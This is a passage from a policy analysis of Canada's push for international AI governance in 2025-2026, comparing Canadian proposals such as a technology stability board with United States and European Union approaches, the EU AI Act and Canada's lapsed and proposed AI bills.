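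Carney made his case in China a week later. Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (2026) reports that he used the phrase at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 November, citing dangers to the economy, biosecurity, democracy and human dignity. He had met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the day before. According to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026), the Canadian account of the meeting recorded an agreement to strengthen cooperation but gave no mechanism or timetable. The same article cites an AFP report that Carney proposed methods for monitoring AI and sharing lessons from incidents. China could accept both proposals without letting foreigners test its models before release, so they are a sensible opening offer, but they fall well short of what Solomon had described in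 September.

Meanwhile, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, where Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He complained that existing protections were fragmented and that governments were often "playing catch-up", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Canada does not appear to have had a notable role at the summit. The UN has far more members than the G7, but Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to run any talks that follow.

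### The board in December

Solomon returned to the subject on 3 December at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa. Days earlier, an apparent attack on federal government systems had affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and about 125,000 documents in an online export control system. He announced $2 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to study cyber defence, and said Canada wanted an international body set up very quickly because AI safety and cybersecurity were urgent. When reporters asked whether the technology stability board was confirmed or still theoretical, Solomon did not answer directly, according to CityNews' *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026).

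## How Canada's position compared with those of the United States and the European Union

Canada cannot set up a technology stability board alone, and the two governments that could help most disagree about how much to control AI. The United States is home to most of the companies that build frontier models, and the European Union has a law that lets officials inspect those models. Canada has few such companies and no such law, so it depends more on persuading others. Between the Kananaskis summit and the end of 2026, the EU mainly changed its laws, Canada mainly changed its diplomacy, and the United States changed its position little.

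| Question | Date | United States | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law | Mid-2025 | No general federal law | AI Act partly in force | None, after a bill lapsed |
| | Late 2026 | State laws, draft federal bill | Model rules enforceable, high-risk rules postponed | Chatbot and privacy bills proposed |
| Testing frontier models | Mid-2025 | Voluntary | Legal duty from August 2025 | Voluntary |
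| | Late 2026 | Voluntary at federal level | Commission can also test models itself | Voluntary, but wants an international board |
| International institutions | Mid-2025 | Refused the Paris statement, signed at Kananaskis | Signed in Paris, took part at Kananaskis | Signed both |
| | Late 2026 | Opposes outside control | Offers partners joint work on testing | Proposes a technology stability board |
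| Stated purpose | Mid-2025 | Winning a race | Trustworthy AI and competitiveness | Adoption and growth |
| | Late 2026 | The same, while managing "bad elements" | The same, plus frontier safety | Trust, opportunity and sovereignty |

### The United States

American policy turned away from safety before Solomon took office. On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he criticised European rules on privacy and online content. The United States then refused to sign the summit's statement. About 60 countries signed, including China and Canada, then led by Justin Trudeau. Britain also refused, but it complained that the text said too little about global governance and national security.

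In June 2025, about two weeks before Kananaskis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick said that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Despite the new name, the centre still works under voluntary agreements with developers to test whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also became responsible for defending American companies against foreign rules.

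The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, is mostly about removing rules, building data centres and selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software. It criticises international bodies, including the G7 and the OECD, for promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. Five weeks earlier, the Trump administration had joined a G7 statement promising to publicise the OECD's reports on an AI code of conduct. The plan still includes safety testing as part of national security, calling for government evaluations of frontier models for national security risks and for research on controlling these models.

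Most binding AI law in the United States comes from the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules. California soon passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar one. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes a draft bill in Congress that would turn the states' approach into one federal framework and override other state laws. It also argues that frontier companies will probably follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as many did with the EU's privacy law. If so, California's law may give Canadians some protection before any Canadian law does.

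Trump set out the American position again at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day after Carney warned there about the lack of global governance. Trump said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report, he then opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". "SI" is short for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI.

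Outlets disagree about one word of that sentence. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on the White House press pool, also has "robust", but Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist". The difference matters for Canada because a United States opposed only to "robust" regulation might still accept a weak international board that shares test methods, while "globalist" sounds aimed at any such board. In both versions Trump said that the United States would not allow measures that control and stifle AI, so a board with power to delay a release looks impossible for now.

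Trump did not announce a new order or bill, as IANS pointed out, but his administration does intervene in AI. Days before the speech, it had moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips through data centres in other countries. In June, its export ban had forced Anthropic to shut down two models. The administration will use strong legal powers over AI when it worries about who gets the technology, but it objects to other governments having a say.

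### The European Union

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It sorts uses of AI into four tiers, with heavier duties for riskier uses:

- **Banned uses**, such as scoring people on their social behaviour or manipulating them in harmful ways. These bans have applied since February 2025.
- **High-risk uses**, such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit, or running safety features in medical devices. Providers must manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight.
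- **Uses that need disclosure.** A chatbot must tell people that they are dealing with a machine, for example, and deepfakes need labels.
- **Everything else**, such as spam filters, which gets no significant new duties.

General-purpose models fit badly into these tiers because one model can write poems, screen job applicants and help with a cyberattack. The Act therefore has separate rules for them, which have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The provider must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents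 and protect the model from theft. Much of this is also in the Hiroshima code, but companies can ignore the code without penalty.

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the rules on models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Developers can still release a model without the Commission's approval, so even the EU lacks the full system of pre-release testing that Solomon described in September. But the EU can act on a bad test result, a power that most of the proposed board's likely members lack.

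The EU has meanwhile relaxed another part of the Act. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. CIGI's *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It* is therefore wrong to call the Act "fully in force" and to cite its obligations for high-risk systems as an example. The postponement took effect within a week of the end of the grace period for companies building frontier models.

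European leaders also began to talk more about frontier risks. In September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the EU wanted to "team up on model evaluation, verification, early warning, AI security" with Canada, Britain and others, according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). This is the closest any large power has come to Canada's proposal. But on the same day, the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said that calls to slow AI development served the interests of American AI companies.

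### Canada's lapsed bill and its replacements

Canada once planned a general AI law too. Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, which lapsed on 6 January 2025 when Trudeau suspended Parliament. As in the EU, the main duties would have applied to the riskiest uses. Companies responsible for "high-impact" systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and bias, monitor whether their measures worked, and report serious harm to the government.

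The EU listed its high-risk uses in the Act, while the Canadian bill left the government to define "high-impact" systems later. Ministers did not propose a list of categories, or duties for general-purpose systems, until late 2023. The bill also had no equivalent of the EU's list of banned uses, and it covered private companies but not government departments.

Enforcement was another weak point, because the bill's AI commissioner would have been an official in the department that promoted the industry. In National Magazine's *Canada sits on the fence in regulating AI*, the researcher Christelle Tessono argued for an independent commissioner and for adopting the EU's approach outright. The complaint about independence was reasonable, although the EU also gave its most important powers over models to the Commission, which both promotes and polices European AI.

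Solomon decided early not to bring back the whole bill. That June, two weeks after his first speech as minister, he told The Logic (2025) that Canada could not stifle innovation by regulating alone, but could not accept a "Wild West" without rules either. He said the government was considering which parts to revive. By autumn he was promising "light, tight, right" regulation (BetaKit, *Evan Solomon teases new AI laws*), a phrase so vague that it could describe almost any law. He had also said that Trudeau's government dwelt too much on AI's dangers (Reevely, 2025, *AI adoption is just as important as AI sovereignty, Solomon says*).

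Solomon sounded firmer before the Senate on 14 April 2026. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, he had summoned OpenAI to Ottawa over how it handled threats that users made to its chatbot. He told senators that the company's system had reported to the FBI, and that he had asked for direct contact with Canadian police instead. When asked whether Canada would keep letting companies set their own standards, he said, "we will not rely simply on self-regulation" (Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). But he wanted the Canadian AI Safety Institute's assessment of OpenAI before choosing any rules, and the existing general code was voluntary, with 48 signatories.

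Solomon gave his clearest view of European regulation in the same session, when he said the Europeans feared that they had "overly constrained innovation" and were "talking about perhaps rolling it back a bit". This was a fair description of the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, which it postponed three months later, but not of its rules for frontier models.

Carney launched the national strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) lists six pillars, starting with protecting Canadians and ending with global alliances. The third still includes adoption by SMEs. The government promised new privacy and online safety laws and more capacity for AI safety work, but no successor to AIDA.

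Culture Minister Marc Miller, not Solomon, introduced the first of those laws to affect AI companies directly, Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. Under the bill, chatbot companies would have to assess and reduce the risk of exposing users to seven kinds of harmful content, such as material that incites violence or pushes children to harm themselves. They would also have to protect younger users and publish safety plans. The Government of Canada (2026) says a new Digital Safety Commission would audit companies, issue orders and impose penalties. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) adds that chatbots would need crisis protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence.

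Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step whose effect would depend on the details. Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, was more critical, calling its mix of platform duties, a social media ban for children, chatbot rules and a powerful regulator a risky "trust us" bet. Both concerns arise because the bill leaves so much to the future regulator, a weakness it shares with AIDA. The bill covers less than AIDA and much less than the EU's law. It deals with what a chatbot says to its users, but would not require a company to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

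### Cooperation with Europe

Canada has moved closer to Europe more through agreements than through law. On 8 December 2025, during the G7 ministers' meeting in Montréal, Solomon and European Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen signed a memorandum of understanding on AI. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union to deepen their collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2025), the two sides agreed to work together on basic research, carry out the G7's AI Adoption Roadmap, and share more information about standards, regulation and training. The memorandum did not commit Canada to adopting European rules on AI. A second memorandum, on digital credentials, went further, aiming for aligned standards and eventually mutual recognition.

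Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University, read the agreements the same way. He saw a "very sincere desire to co-operate on regulation" but no plan to adopt European rules "wholesale" (CFJC Today, *Canada wraps up G7 tech ministers’ meeting after signing EU, U.K. deals*, 2025). When a senator asked in April how the agreements might influence Canada's standards and oversight, Solomon talked about trade, shared research and joint investment before safety.

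The partnership with Germany has gone further. The two countries announced a Digital Alliance in Montréal and then formed a Sovereign Technology Alliance, meant to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. Its most concrete results are a joint investment of up to $300 million in Bengio's LawZero, which fits Solomon's figure of $150 million for Canada's share, and support for Cohere's growth after its merger with the German AI company Aleph Alpha. When Solomon visited Berlin in November 2026, he and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, also stressed "common AI standards", but the announcement did not specify any (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026)).

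In March 2026, Canada and Norway committed to explore both Norwegian participation in the alliance and work on frontier models that have safety as a "foundational design principle", according to the Government of Norway's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*. This commits them only to consider cooperating, but the safety wording is more direct than anything the G7 had agreed at Kananaskis nine months earlier.

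### Whether Canada followed Washington

In the month Solomon took office, Geist (2025), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, wrote that Canada could lose companies and capital if it copied Europe, and could lack an effective response to real harm if it copied the United States.

Kraus's 2025 article on liberal democracies' retreat from AI safety, which covers the Kananaskis summit, comes closest to saying that Canada followed Washington. The evidence is mostly about wording and timing. Vance dismissed talk of safety in February, Solomon played down regulation in his first speech in June, and the G7 leaders left the word "safety" out of their statement a week later. Canada plausibly had an economic reason to follow as well. *Finding the balance*, by the Canadian law firm Osler, argues that burdensome rules could drive AI companies to places with lighter ones, and names the American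 approach as the reason for concern. Washington could therefore have influenced Canada without asking for anything.

Trudeau's political troubles, not American pressure, caused AIDA to lapse two weeks before Trump returned to office. Canada did drop a digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it, but there is no record of a similar concession on AI. The EU was also promoting investment and simpler rules by then, so a Canadian minister's emphasis on growth could have followed the EU's example as easily as the American one.

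Solomon himself is the main proponent of the other reading, that Canada sought a middle course. In Montréal he said the European agreements were not about "picking sides" and warned against treating regulation as an "on-off switch". Canada signed agreements with the EU, Germany and Britain that week but announced none with the United States. He was blunter in September 2026, after American officials had urged G20 countries to keep new rules to a minimum. He told Hemmadi (2026), in *Solomon says Canada will stick with its own AI rules*, that Canada would protect its citizens "on our own terms" and go ahead with its privacy and online harms bills.

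"Middle course" fairly describes Solomon's diplomacy but overstates his record on law. A middle position between the EU's binding rules and Washington's lack of them would require some binding rules, and in 2025 Canada had none specific to frontier models. A developer deciding whether to release such a model faced much the same legal position in Toronto as in Texas. Even in late 2026, California required more of frontier developers than Canada did, and Bill C-34 would not close that gap.

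Canada's clearest disagreement with Washington in 2025 was over dependence on American technology. The United States planned for its allies to use American technology, and Paul Samson of CIGI expected the Trump administration to offer countries deals built largely on US systems. Solomon, by contrast, was talking about moving "from reliance to resilience". He told the Senate this mattered because data stored in Canada on an American company's cloud could still be subject to American law. Canada had sided with Europe on this issue months before it began campaigning for an international safety board.
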